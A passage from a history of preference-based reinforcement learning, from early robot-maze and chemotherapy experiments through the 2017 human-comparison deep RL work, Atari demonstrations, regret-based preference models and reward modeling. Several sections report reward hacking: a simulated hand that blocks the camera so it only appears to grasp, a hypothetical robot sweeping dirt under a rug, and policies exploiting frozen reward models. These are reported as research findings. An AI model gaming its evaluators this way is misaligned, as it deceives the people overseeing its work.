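In that experiment, a robot had to cross a maze. Its policy was a small neural network with 121 weights. Its eight infrared sensors reached only six centimeters, so they gave the same readings anywhere far from a wall. A program acted as the expert, preferring whichever run got closer to the goal or reached it sooner. Over 41 repetitions, the robot reached the goal after an average of 39 demonstrations. Without the learned score, the expert had to judge every candidate, and the robot needed 140 demonstrations. In a second task, two robots had to explore an arena while staying near each other, and the learned score reduced the number of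 demonstrations by a factor of about ten.

The method needed fewer demonstrations mostly because it used the histogram. When Akrour and colleagues fitted the score to the network's weights instead, it saved no demonstrations. Learning from preferences was also not always the best approach. On a four-by-four grid, the preference method took about 30 steps to find the best policy, while a search that ignored the expert and only looked for new behavior took about 20. The same search did badly in the maze.

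Akrour and colleagues designed the method for robots without a simulator, but they tested it only in simulation so that others could reproduce the results. They proved convergence only for a toy problem in which the learner moves left or right along a row of positions.

### Ranking single actions

The German group came from preference learning, the branch of machine learning that predicts rankings. Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues were bothered by arbitrary reward values, and *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* gives an example from an earlier study that used reinforcement learning to plan chemotherapy. The researchers in that study set the reward for a patient's death at −60. Their reward function needed four thresholds and eight scores in all, and they acknowledged that these choices strongly influenced the results.

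Cheng and colleagues' program learns which actions are better in a given situation. It takes a set of sample situations and simulates each possible action, following the current policy afterward. Whenever one action leads to a clearly better outcome than another, the program records that preference. It then trains one small classifier for each pair of actions. In a new situation, the classifiers vote, and the policy chooses the action with the most support. The program then repeats the process with this improved policy.

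The method that Cheng and colleagues built on learned from a situation only if one action was clearly better than all the others. This wastes information when there are many similar actions. If a program can push a cart with any of 17 forces to balance a pole, the best two or three may be almost equally good, so there is no clear best action. But most of the 136 possible pairs may have a clear winner. Cheng and colleagues tested both methods on pole balancing and Mountain Car with 3, 5, 9 and 17 actions. As the number of actions grew, the older method's best success rate fell, while the ranking method's stayed about the same.

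These tests used the simulator's ordinary numerical rewards to determine which action was better. The results are therefore good evidence that rankings use data efficiently, but they don't show whether a machine can learn without rewards.

The second experiment used no numerical rewards. It simulated 1,000 cancer patients, each of whom received one of four drug doses every month for six months. If a patient survived under only one of two treatments, that treatment was preferred. If the patient survived under both, the preferred treatment had to be at least as good on both the tumor's final size and the highest toxicity during treatment. If each treatment was better on one measure, the program counted them as incomparable and learned nothing from the pair.

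On 200 new patients, no random mixture of the four constant doses could beat the learned policy on both toxicity and tumor size. This is a modest success, because none of the constant doses was beaten on both measures either. The experiment therefore can't show that the learned policy was better than, say, always giving the medium dose. That would require deciding how much toxicity a smaller tumor is worth, which Cheng and colleagues wanted to avoid.

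Nobody answered any questions in this study either. The method also needs a simulator that can restart from any chosen situation, a requirement Akrour and colleagues were trying to avoid.

### Preferences without a common scale

The next year, the German group tried to formulate the approach more generally in a longer journal article, *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012). The article starts from a person who compares trajectories. She may prefer one, find them equally good, or be unable to compare them.

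Comparing policies is harder, because a policy can produce different trajectories on different occasions. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives every trajectory a number and compares the averages. Fürnkranz and colleagues use stochastic dominance instead. Policy $\pi$ is at least as good as policy $\pi'$ if, for every trajectory $\sigma$,

$$P_{\pi}(\text{at least as good as } \sigma) \;\ge\; P_{\pi'}(\text{at least as good as } \sigma)$$

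In this example, a treatment has three possible outcomes: good, fair and bad. Plan X leads to them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and plan Y with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. X is better because it has a higher chance of a good outcome (0.5 against 0.4) and of at least a fair one (0.8 against 0.7). Plan Z, with probabilities 0.6, 0 and 0.4, has a higher chance of a good outcome than X but a lower chance of at least a fair one (0.6 against 0.8), so neither dominates the other.

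Assigning numbers to the outcomes would give an answer, but it would depend on the numbers chosen. If good, fair and bad outcomes are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, X beats Z by 1.3 to 1.2. If a good outcome is worth 4 points instead, Z beats X by 2.4 to 2.3. People who agree on the order of the outcomes can therefore disagree about which plan is best.

Without a common numerical scale, there may be no single best policy, and the learner can't use the Bellman equation, on which most reinforcement learning relies. The equation sets the value of a situation equal to the immediate reward plus the (discounted) value of whatever comes next, which lets a program pass what it learns about one situation back to the situations before it. Fürnkranz and colleagues had no equivalent for preferences and called such an equivalent the "key missing link". They also left open the question of when choosing the preferred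 action in each situation leads to the best policy overall. Methods that turn comparisons into a numerical score, as Akrour's did, avoid both problems by assuming that a common scale exists.

Their main example of preferences that people already provide was chess. Experts often annotate published games with marks for moves, from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move, and symbols that show which side is ahead. These annotations have a clear order but no natural numerical values. Preferences between moves also don't translate directly into preferences between positions, because an excellent move may only prevent immediate defeat and still leave the player in a bad position.

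Wirth and Fürnkranz tried this in *On Learning from Game Annotations* (2014). They used experts' marks to learn how to evaluate positions, but the chess program played somewhat worse with the learned evaluation than with its hand-tuned one. They suspected that experts annotate mainly interesting positions, so their marks rarely cover basic facts, such as the advantage of an extra piece. The marks came from people, unlike the simulated judgments in the 2011 experiments, and had gaps that a simulated expert's would not.

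### Choosing the next question

The Paris group meanwhile tried to ask the expert fewer questions. In *APRIL* (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning), Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) keep most of the earlier method but ask the expert only whether each new run is better than the best one so far. They also replace the exploration bonus with a rule for choosing which run to show her.

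The rule takes into account that many different weightings of the states may agree with everything the expert has said. For each of them, it asks how good the better of the two runs would be, and it then takes the average. If $u$ is the histogram of the new run and $u^*$ that of the best run so far, the expected utility of selection is

$$\text{EUS}(u) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\max(\langle w, u\rangle,\; \langle w, u^*\rangle)\big]$$

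where the average covers all the weight vectors $w$ that fit her answers.

Suppose two weightings are equally likely, and the best run so far scores 5 under both. A safe new run scores 5.5 under one and 5 under the other, while a risky one scores 8 and 1. The safe run has the higher average, 5.25 against 4.5, but the expert keeps the old run if the new one turns out worse. The risky run's expected utility of selection is therefore (8 + 5)/2, or 6.5, compared with 5.25 for the safe run, so the rule shows the expert the risky run.

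With hundreds of states, nobody can compute this average exactly. Akrour and colleagues therefore imagine each possible answer in turn. They add "the new run wins" to the list of comparisons and solve the support vector problem to get weights $w^+$, then do the same with "the new run loses" to get $w^-$. Write $F$ for the value of the expression the problem minimizes. A large $F$ means that the imagined answer fits poorly with the earlier ones, so they give it less weight:

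$$\text{AEUS}(u) = \frac{\langle w^+, u\rangle}{F(w^+)} + \frac{\langle w^-, u^*\rangle}{F(w^-)}$$

A policy's value is this quantity averaged over several of its runs. The shortcut came close to a direct estimate of the true average in an artificial test with up to 100 dimensions, though it became less accurate as the number of dimensions grew.

Akrour and colleagues then compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning on two tasks, averaging results over 101 repetitions. The tasks were Mountain Car, with a 37-parameter policy, and a version of the cancer problem, with a 397-parameter policy.

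| | Mountain Car | Cancer treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the policy | 37 | 397 |
| What the simulated expert preferred | Reaching the top sooner, or getting closer to it | A smaller sum of tumor size and toxicity after 12 months |
| Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy | After 7 rounds on average | In round 2 |
| APRIL caught up | After 15 comparisons | After 15 comparisons |

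Inverse reinforcement learning was faster on both tasks, but it started with an expert's demonstration, while APRIL received only a yes or no after each run. CMA-ES, a standard evolutionary optimizer, did not catch up on either task in the time allowed.

Fifteen comparisons is very few, and they were enough partly because the tasks were simple. Fifteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most $2^{15}$, or 32,768, possibilities, so most of the information about how to act must have come from elsewhere. Some came from the robot's unsupervised trials, and some from describing behavior in a way that made good policies easy to pick out. The cancer experiment also set aside Cheng's objection, since its simulated expert added tumor size to toxicity, which is effectively a numerical reward.

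### Comparing short clips

Akrour's expert had to watch an entire run before judging it. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) presented a method that showed the expert two short snippets starting from the same situation. The snippets lasted 10 steps for Mountain Car and 300 for balancing a bicycle, which was still only a few seconds of riding.

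Their program doesn't learn a score for good behavior. It assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind, with parameters $\theta^*$, and prefers whichever snippet looks more like what that policy would have done. Let $d(\xi, \theta^*)$ be the expected distance between snippet $\xi$ and the target policy's behavior, adding up the differences in situation and action at each step. The probability that she prefers snippet $i$ to snippet $j$ is then

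$$P(\xi_i \succ \xi_j) = \Phi\left(\frac{d(\xi_j, \theta^*) - d(\xi_i, \theta^*)}{\sigma}\right)$$

This is Thurstone's law of comparative judgment again, with similarity to a target in place of the strength of an impression. When both snippets are equally far from the target, she chooses at random.

The program starts with a broad range of possible target policies and uses each answer to update their probabilities. At the end, it adopts the most probable policy it has found. It has no reward to maximize, so it doesn't need reinforcement learning to find a policy.

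To choose a question, the program can draw two plausible target policies and look for a starting point from which they behave differently. Or it can generate many candidate pairs and pick the one whose answer should change its estimate of the target policy most. The second method usually worked slightly better but took about ten times as much computing.

On Mountain Car, 50 questions chosen the second way worked as well as more than 500 random ones. Many random policies for that task behave almost identically, so a random pair of snippets often gives the expert no reason to prefer either one. Choosing questions carefully helped only a little on the bicycle task and on a simulated gymnast who swings into a handstand. For the gymnast, 25 random questions were enough.

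The test favored the method because the simulated expert had a target policy and its answers, including its occasional errors, followed the formula the learner assumed. A person might judge differently. If a rider recovers balance in a way the expert had never imagined, the expert may still recognize it as better. Wilson's program would treat her choice as evidence about a target policy that doesn't exist. Learning a score avoids this problem and lets a machine become better than any behavior the expert could specify.

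Later work continued to use short snippets, however. They are quicker to judge than full runs, and each answer refers to a smaller stretch of behavior, so the learner can more easily work out which behavior the expert preferred. Akrour and colleagues had written in both 2011 and 2012 that an expert might like or dislike only a fragment of a run. Christiano and colleagues later compared short clips too, but did not require both to start from the same situation.

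### Later methods

By 2013 the field had a name and its own workshop. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a preliminary survey written for that workshop, Wirth and Fürnkranz reported that the field was growing in popularity, but that it was "still unclear what exactly preference learning is" and how it related to other kinds of reinforcement learning.

One weakness of the early methods was that they relied on the expert to answer correctly. APRIL assumed that some set of weights fit all her answers, so one careless answer could permanently rule out the right weights. In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues gave the program an estimate of the user's competence so it could discount answers that were probably mistakes. They also presented the approach as a new kind of programming, in which the user writes no instructions. She only says which of two solutions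 she prefers, and the computer then proposes another. The program solved several standard problems after a handful of these exchanges.

In *Active Reward Learning* (2014), Daniel, Viering and colleagues trained a robot to grasp objects, a task with no reliable automatic measure of success. A person gave some of the robot's attempts numerical ratings, and the program fitted a reward model that also estimated its own uncertainty. The program requested a rating only when one seemed useful, and used the model to score the other attempts. The learned reward also carried over to a similar task. Although the method used ratings instead of comparisons, it was closer to modern RLHF than most preference-based work in two respects. The feedback came from real people, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained on a separate reward model.

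The other obstacle was the need for a simulator. In *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016) note that existing preference methods for continuous movement needed a known or estimated model of the robot's surroundings, which is often unavailable and hard to learn. They estimated a reward function from comparisons of trajectories and gave it to an algorithm that learns from experience alone. The algorithm limits how much each update can change the policy, which keeps the policy's behavior varied for longer, so the expert keeps seeing trajectories different enough to be worth comparing. They report that the method learned continuous control from a small number of preferences and compared well with the best earlier methods.

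By 2016, academic researchers had combined comparisons of trajectories, a learned reward function and a general reinforcement learning algorithm that limited the size of its updates. Developers later trained language models with PPO and a KL penalty, which also limit changes to the policy, though in different ways and partly for different reasons.

The two groups of 2011 eventually worked together. Akrour moved to Darmstadt and wrote the field's main review with Fürnkranz and two others. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) sorts the methods by what the expert compares (actions, situations or trajectories) and by what the program learns from her answers. Wilson's program learned a policy directly, Cheng's learned to predict preferences between actions, and Akrour's learned a numerical score. The survey concludes that comparing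 trajectories is least demanding for the expert, but the program must then work out which actions mattered.

Wirth and colleagues submitted the first full survey of preference-based reinforcement learning in December 2016 and published it a year later. In between, Christiano and colleagues released the deep-learning version of the method, so the survey was partly out of date when it appeared.

### Why the work stayed small

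Between 2011 and 2016, researchers rarely applied preference-based reinforcement learning to anything beyond textbook problems. They trained agents to drive a car up a hill, balance poles and bicycles, cross small mazes and treat simulated patients. Several limitations, some more serious than others, kept the method from harder tasks.

The most serious limitation was how the programs described behavior. Akrour's histogram needs no expert knowledge, but the number of states it has to store grows exponentially with the number of independent quantities in the sensor readings. If each quantity has ten distinguishable levels, two quantities give 100 combinations and eight give 100 million. A robot usually visits only a small part of that space, and in the maze experiment the program stored fewer than 1,000 states, but the method would be impractical for a camera with thousands of pixels. The histogram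 also ignores order. A robot that picks up a cup and then puts it down may spend the same fraction of time in each state as one that does the reverse, and if so, the two behaviors get the same score whatever the weights are.

Wilson and colleagues' policies used features that the designers had chosen for each task, such as a car's position and speed, and powers and products of the two. This works when a few measurements describe the whole situation. For a video game or a cluttered room, someone would first have to design features that capture what matters, which can be as hard as writing the reward function.

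A second limit was the amount of practice required. In the maze experiment, the robot made 70 unsupervised runs of up to 2,000 steps before each new demonstration, so 39 demonstrations take about five million steps. A real robot acting ten times a second would need roughly six days without a break to train a network of 121 weights. Cheng and colleagues plotted their Mountain Car results on a scale that runs to a billion simulated actions. Random variation also improves a policy more slowly as the number of weights grows, because fewer of the variations help.

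The small number of questions was largely the researchers' choice rather than a third limit. Akrour and colleagues aimed for between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings because they expected an expert's time to be scarce. A simulated expert, however, can answer thousands of questions without taking up anyone's time. If more answers alone had been enough to solve harder problems, researchers could have shown it in simulation. With a linear score over a fixed set of features, extra comparisons soon stop helping, because more data can't make the score represent anything more complicated.

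Simulated experts let researchers repeat an experiment 101 times and compare methods fairly, which would have been tedious with people, but they also limited what the field could claim. A program can prefer one run to another only if a programmer has already written down what counts as better. In the maze, that was the distance to the goal and the time taken to reach it, both of which would have worked well as a reward. These experiments are therefore good evidence that the algorithms could recover a known goal from a few comparisons. They are much weaker evidence that the algorithms could learn goals that people can recognize but not write down, which were the reason for the approach.

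When this work began, methods for learning features from raw images and training larger policies with those features barely existed. Neural networks that learned to play Atari games directly from the screen appeared in 2013, and more stable algorithms for training large policies followed in 2015. Researchers designed most of the preference-based methods described here before those tools were widely available, for learners that used only a few hundred numbers.

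## Human preferences meet deep reinforcement learning, 2017 and 2018

In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a version of preference-based reinforcement learning that used deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. It learned to play Atari games from screen images and to control simulated robots far more complicated than the carts and poles of earlier work. It used Akrour's basic loop and followed Wilson in using short clips. Research on AI safety motivated the work.

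### The safety motive

A year earlier, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had described five practical problems that could lead AI systems to cause accidents. Two of its six authors, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, also worked on the 2017 paper. One of the problems was scalable oversight, which arises when people can recognize a good result but can't check for it often. For an office-cleaning robot, the user's real standard might be how happy she would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. She can't do that for every training example, so the designer substitutes a quicker test, such as whether any dirt is visible. The robot can then pass by sweeping the mess under a rug.

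Amodei and colleagues suggested studying this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a program is shown its reward only a small fraction of the time but has to do well all the time. The simplest solution they listed was to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions wherever the reward is missing. They proposed trying this first on simple control tasks, with the reward visible in a random tenth of attempts, then on Atari games, and then on something like robot locomotion, with a person supplying the rewards. The 2017 experiments largely followed this plan, but people compared clips instead of giving rewards.

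According to a footnote, this proposal drew heavily on an informal essay by one of its authors. The essay appeared on ai-control, Paul Christiano's blog about designs for safe AI, which had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. In another post, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano considered a system that always chooses the action its operator would, on reflection, rate most highly, and compared it with one that maximizes a formula for good outcomes.

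The 2017 method mixes the two designs. Its reward comes from people's judgments, but the policy learns to maximize total reward over time, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. TAMER is closer to Christiano's earlier proposal because it takes the action with the highest predicted approval and ignores later rewards.

OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented the new method as a step toward safe AI because people would no longer have to write goal functions. To make advanced systems safer, the method had to work with the best reinforcement learning algorithms then available, accept judgments from non-experts, and require little of their time.

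### The algorithm

Christiano and colleagues split the training loop into three processes that run at the same time. One trains the policy, another sends pairs of clips to a person, and the third fits the reward model to the person's choices. No process waits for another to finish, so the policy can keep training while the person compares two clips.

The clips last one to two seconds. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the clip's length. Christiano and colleagues tried to use the shortest clips in this proportional range.

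For Atari games, the reward model takes four consecutive screen images, each 84 by 84 pixels, and produces one number. The network learns which features of the images matter, so people no longer have to design them, which was the main limit on earlier methods.

A network that can learn its own features can also fit a few thousand comparisons too closely and predict new ones badly. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained an ensemble of three reward networks, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, then put their outputs on the same scale and averaged them. For each network, they held out about 37 percent of the data as a test. If the network did much worse on the held-out comparisons than on its training data, the program increased a penalty on large weights.

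The assumption that one answer in ten is random changes the Bradley-Terry prediction to

$$P'(A \succ B) = 0.9\,P(A \succ B) + 0.05$$

The predicted probability now stays between 0.05 and 0.95. If the scores of two clips differ by 10 points and an annotator picks the lower-scoring one by mistake, the loss is about 3, instead of about 10 under the original formula, so the mistake has less influence on the reward model.

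To choose questions, the program draws about ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs. Each network in the ensemble predicts which clip in each pair the person will prefer, and the person sees the pairs on which the predictions differ most. Her answer should be informative if the three networks give the left clip a 90, 50 and 10 percent chance of winning, but probably not if all three give it 90 percent. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation. They would rather have estimated how valuable each answer would be, as APRIL did.

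Requests for comparisons also became less frequent during training. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed behavior from an untrained policy. The rate of requests then fell gradually, reaching half its starting level after two million steps. This schedule gave the policy a usable reward model early on and saved some comparisons for behavior that appeared later. For Atari, the reward model learned from only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones would have enough influence.

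The reward keeps changing as the reward model learns, which can cause problems for some reinforcement learning algorithms. Christiano and colleagues chose policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and had worked with changing rewards in earlier research. They used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, for the robots. TRPO limits the size of each update, which can leave the policy exploring too little when the reward changes, so they used a bonus for varied behavior to correct for this.

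They also removed clues to the goal from the tasks. They covered the score on the Atari screen with a black patch. In the standard robot tasks, an attempt ends when the robot falls over, which gives the program information about the goal even without a reward, so they made every attempt continue regardless of what the robot did.

### Results on familiar tasks

The first experiments used tasks with a known reward function, which the researchers hid from the program but could use to measure its progress. Contractors made most of the human comparisons, spending three to five seconds on each. In other runs, an automated judge always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

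On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, though it was less stable. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the learned reward did slightly better than the true one. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this is because the reward model gives credit for behavior that usually leads to reward later, which makes learning easier. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were clearly better. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips where the robot was standing upright, which helped more than the bonus for staying upright in the original reward function.

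The seven Atari games were harder. With a simulated judge, the results were:

| Game | Compared with training on the game's own score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close, even with only 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Eventually close, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Much better than at the start, but never equal |
| Enduro | Difficult to learn in both cases |

People made 5,500 comparisons for each game. On most games, their comparisons worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse. They often worked about as well as 40 percent fewer simulated comparisons.

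In Qbert, where the player changes the color of blocks by hopping on them, the program trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game are confusing to judge. In Enduro, a racing game, the driver scores by passing other cars, which a program acting randomly rarely does. People rewarded any progress toward passing a car, so the program trained on their judgments did better than one trained on the score with the same kind of algorithm.

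Each result with human judges comes from a single run, whereas the simulated results are averages of five runs for the robots and three for Atari. Deep reinforcement learning results can vary considerably between runs, so the human result on any one task may be partly due to luck. The results across all fifteen tasks are better evidence, and they show that people's comparisons can replace a reward function on many tasks. They don't show precisely how people compare with a simulated judge.

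The goals in these experiments could also be written down, and the contractors received written rules for comparing clips. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, they had to prefer the clip where the robot's center moved further to the right or, in a near tie, the one where its center was higher, which a program could also judge. The Atari contractors played each game for five minutes before following a similar guide.

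### The backflip

To test goals that no one had written as a reward function, the researchers taught new behaviors by making the comparisons themselves. Hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from about 900 comparisons in less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, the program learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the scenery disrupted its driving.

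OpenAI said Hopper accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience during that hour of human judgment. For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip. The function multiplies the speed of backward rotation by a factor that depends on the robot's height and movement. The resulting flip worked, but OpenAI considered it much less elegant.

People can therefore write down the goal of a backflip with some effort, and comparisons only made it quicker to specify. The backflip is also a single example, and the people who designed the method judged the result. Even so, it was the strongest demonstration yet that people could teach a machine something new by choosing between clips, because the choices came from people rather than a simulated judge.

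### What the parts contributed

Using simulated judges, Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. Performance suffered most when they collected all the comparisons at the start. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. The researchers concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training.

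Choosing questions by disagreement was much less important, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random. Earlier researchers had put much of their effort into selecting questions because they expected to ask only a few dozen. Selection matters less when researchers can ask hundreds or thousands of quick questions.

On the robot tasks, clips worked much better than single images. Longer clips were more informative overall, but less informative per image.

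Another test compared choices with exact numerical scores. The simulated judge reported the true total reward of each clip, and the network learned to predict it. An exact score contains far more information than a choice, but on the robot tasks, learning from scores worked much worse than learning from comparisons, probably because rewards varied greatly in size and were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the researchers reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither approach was consistently better. The advantage of comparisons therefore doesn't come only from people being inconsistent with numbers.

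In one failure that OpenAI described, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the human judges to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

More comparisons would have fixed the Pong failure, because anyone who saw the endless rallies could have marked them as bad. Extra data of this kind would not have helped with the hand, because the judges preferred those clips and the reward model had correctly learned their mistaken judgments. The white lines worked because the researchers had noticed the problem and could see its cause.

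### What it cost

Training a program on one Atari game took about a day on a rented computer and cost about $25. Five thousand human comparisons took about five hours, which came to about $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would have diminishing returns, because human labor already cost about as much as computing.

The method was this cheap because people saw only a small fraction of the training. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, or roughly 900 hours of play. The clips in 5,500 comparisons contain at most 275,000 steps, about half of one percent of the total. If a person had needed to watch all 900 hours, wages alone would have exceeded $6,000.

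These figures cover one successful run and leave out the researchers' time, failed attempts, and the nontrivial work of instructing and scheduling contractors. The Hopper run, for example, progressed irregularly because one contractor didn't keep to the usual schedule. The estimate also depends on tasks that anyone can judge in a few seconds.

### Adding demonstrations

A program can't learn from comparisons about situations it never reaches. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a player must make a long series of precise moves before scoring any points. A program that acts randomly almost never gets that far, so nearly every clip shows similar failures.

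*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) addressed this by starting with recordings of an expert player. The policy first learned to imitate the recordings. Reinforcement learning then improved the policy using a reward model fitted to comparisons, while it continued to train on the recordings. In some runs, the program also created comparisons itself by pairing the expert's clips with its own early ones and marking the expert's as better.

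They tested nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons each, mostly from a simulated judge. Combining comparisons with demonstrations beat pure imitation on every game except Private Eye, where imitation is hard to beat even for programs with access to the score. Without demonstrations, comparisons led to no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. On Qbert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without them. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level.

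Demonstrations hurt performance on Enduro because the expert was a fairly poor player. The program still played better than the expert on both Enduro and Pong, which it could not have done by imitation alone.

Ibarz and colleagues also studied reward hacking more closely. In the 2017 Pong test, the reward model had seen only early play, so its failure was not very surprising. Ibarz and colleagues instead took fully trained reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and trained a new policy from scratch on each. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies did much worse than the originals. The predicted reward kept rising while the actual score collapsed.

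A reward model that has guided one policy to success may therefore be unsafe for training another. During the original run, people (or the simulated judge) had corrected each loophole as the policy found it, but the new policy found different ones. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when the comparisons had stopped. This is good evidence for collecting comparisons online in games where a bad outcome is easy to see. But online collection can't correct an error that the judges don't notice, as the robot hand had already shown.

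Human judges did worse than the simulated one on several games. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, people seem to have preferred clips where the program was exploring in a promising direction, to encourage it. This sometimes created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the program repeated the encouraged behavior without going further. Similar encouragement had helped on Enduro in 2017, so whether human guidance helps may depend on whether the rewarded step leads toward the goal.

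Some details of the 2017 algorithm turned out to be unnecessary. Ibarz and colleagues kept the learned reward model and the continuing supply of comparisons, but used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, one that estimates the value of each action. They also chose questions at random, because selecting them by disagreement brought no improvement.

*Deep TAMER* (2017), by Garrett Warnell and colleagues, appeared three months after the OpenAI and DeepMind paper. It works like the original TAMER but uses a deep network to predict the trainer's approval. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, the trained program played better than its human trainers, so with this kind of feedback, too, people can teach a skill they don't have.

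### Do people add up rewards?

All these reward models assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this is often wrong. Two of them, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, created TAMER.

Suppose a robot loses one point for every step it takes to reach a goal, and it starts five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other, two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each one half the time, but almost anyone would choose the first.

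Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far the behavior falls short of the best possible behavior. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total reward the robot can still earn from situation $s$, and let $R$ be the total reward in the clip. If chance plays no part,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

The robot starts with $V^* = -5$. After two steps toward the goal, $V^*$ is −3, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps away, $V^*$ is −7, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Putting the difference in regret into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98 percent chance that people will prefer the clip moving toward the goal.

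The two models also handle luck differently. If someone buys a lottery ticket and wins, the total reward is high, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. The general form of regret scores the decision by its expected result.

Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, regret-based preferences always contain enough information to recover the best policies, whereas preferences based on total reward may not. In one example, a safe action earns nothing, while a gamble has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10 points. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is above 10 points. A perfectly consistent judge who looks at totals will rank a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss, whether the prize is 9 points or 11, so her choices can't show which action is better. If she made random errors, their frequency would give some indication of the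 size of the prize.

They tested the idea on people recruited online, who learned to steer a delivery van around a grid of streets. The van earned money at its destination and lost money for hitting a sheep. After removing participants who hadn't understood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Regret predicted people's choices better than total reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62, but neither model predicted them very well, since guessing gave 0.69. On average, the regret model gave the option people chose a typical probability of about 0.57, and the total reward model gave it about 0.54.

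With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always led to nearly optimal policies, but with 18 to 90, the regret model succeeded more often. The researchers had collected some of the comparisons to help the total-reward model, which, without them, did worse than random behavior.

One possible reply is that people judge as they are asked to. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to consider only events they saw in the clip and to ignore how the player had got there, which is close to asking them to add up rewards. Knox and colleagues agree that training and interface design can influence people's choices. But Ibarz's annotators had the same instruction, and some still seem to have judged clips by where the behavior was leading.

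The usual model may also work despite being wrong. The regret formula is the total-reward formula with each action's reward replaced by its advantage under the best policy. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) therefore examines what happens when people judge by regret but a program interprets their choices using the total-reward formula. The "reward" it learns is then an estimate of the advantage, which is how good each action is compared with the best one available. In the example above, that is 0 for a step toward the goal and −2 for a step away, so a policy that picks the action with the highest number will still reach the goal.

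Regret is hard to use mainly because the program has to know the best possible behavior under every reward function it considers. Knox and colleagues used an approximation in a small grid with six reward features, and left larger tasks and deep networks to later work. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise that accounts for the value of the situation at the end of a clip but requires less knowledge of how the environment works.

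*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that the two models make the same predictions when two segments start from the same situation, continue to the end of the task, and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the same question meet these conditions if the conversation ends there. The objection is therefore more serious for clips of robots and games than for single answers from a language model.

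### Reward modeling as a research program

By the end of 2018, the method had worked on games and simulated robots, where a person can judge the behavior in seconds. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked whether it could also work for tasks that people can't easily judge. All of them worked at DeepMind, and three had co-written the 2017 paper. They called the method reward modeling and said it separates what a system should achieve from how it achieves it.

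Their proposal assumes that a program can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They support the second assumption with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take enormously long, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They acknowledge exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer can be as hard as working it out. Asking for an explanation as well can help, because checking an explanation is usually easier than coming up with one.

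For harder tasks, they proposed recursive reward modeling, in which systems trained on simpler tasks help people judge systems trained on harder ones. For example, if a developer wanted to train a system to write fantasy novels, having a person read a whole novel for every judgment would take far too long. Other systems could summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and a person would use their reports to judge the book. The developer would also train each of these assistants by reward modeling, on a narrower task than writing a novel.

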